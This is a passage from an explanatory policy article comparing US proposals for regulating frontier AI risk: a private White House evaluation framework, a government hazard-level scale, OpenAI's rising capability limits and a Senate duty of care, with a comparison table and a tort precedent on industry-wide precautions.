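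The US government may have stricter standards that it hasn't published. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes the government's discussions with the leading companies in August about a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House planned to share the details only with selected companies. If the framework sets an acceptable level of risk, then customers, employees and rivals can't use it to hold a developer to account.

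### A government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy outline from November, would give the government much more control. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards required at each level. The idea comes from the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. The AI levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

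A hazard level is closer to a capability threshold than to an approved probability of catastrophe. It determines which safeguards a model needs, and more dangerous models need more of them. That would counter the temptation to use safety gains as room for more capability, since a developer that made its model more dangerous would have to strengthen its safeguards again. Within a level, however, a developer that had installed all the required safeguards would have no duty to do more. Developers near a boundary would also have a reason to move their model into the lower level, either by making it less dangerous or by disputing the assessment.

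Federal examiners working inside the companies might supply some of the pressure to keep reducing risk that Norway lacked. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during a model's development, when changes are cheaper. But under the outline, they would check whether safeguards matched the model's risk, and would have no general duty to look for further improvements.

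American defence contractors can often avoid liability if they built equipment to precise government-approved specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew about. The outline warns that such a compliance defence could shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have anticipated. It would make companies liable if they knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented their systems' safety. This would apply to defence AI, and a company that disclosed a risk but did little to reduce it might still escape liability.

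### OpenAI's rising limits

OpenAI had promised proposals for controlling the pace of development. On 30 November, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) explains that developers would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

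These limits would rise over time instead of tightening, but they could still reduce risk. In the earlier model, a developer choosing how capable to make its AI used every safety improvement to increase capability. If an agreed limit held capability fixed, a method that halved the danger would halve the risk, say from 0.1% to 0.05%. Once the developer had shown adequate safeguards and doubled capability under the next limit, the risk would return to 0.1%. The benefit would last only as long as each limit did, unless the standard for adequate safeguards became stricter at every step.

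The proposal rewards safety work in a way that an ordinary limit doesn't, because a developer needs better safeguards to release a more capable model. But the developer will want safeguards just good enough to pass, and developers would all gain from an easy test. The measure of capability is also disputed. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

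### A duty of care

The closest American equivalent of ALARP may come from the Senate. Negotiators there have discussed a duty of care that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government could also block models it judged unsafe, and that companies could challenge those decisions in court. The commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The senators had not published a text as of September and were still negotiating in October.

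The table compares this idea with the other rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Who decides what is acceptable | What could push a compliant developer further |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | The developer, with questions from the AI Office | Duty to keep frameworks and tests up to date |
| SB 53 | In force | The developer | Public disclosure |
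| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked draft, under revision | The developer, unless a court blocks the model | Outside evaluations and liability |
| Joint Commitment | Voluntary | The developer | Auditors and a board committee |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Policy outline | Government agencies | Examiners inside the company |
| OpenAI's rising limits | Proposal | Developers jointly | Safeguards needed to pass the next limit |
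| Senate duty of care | Under negotiation | The government and the courts | Proof of reasonable steps on request |

None of these has an approved probability of catastrophe, a schedule for reducing one, or a charge that rises with risk.

The effect of a duty of care would depend on what courts considered reasonable. A duty to do only what competitors did would be weaker than a duty to match the best of them. But American courts have sometimes demanded more than an industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners provided radios at the time. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful precaution. The same reasoning could require an AI developer to adopt cheap safeguards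 that no developer yet uses, even if its risk was already below an approved level. Somebody would still have to identify the safeguards, and a court would usually hear about them only after the harm.
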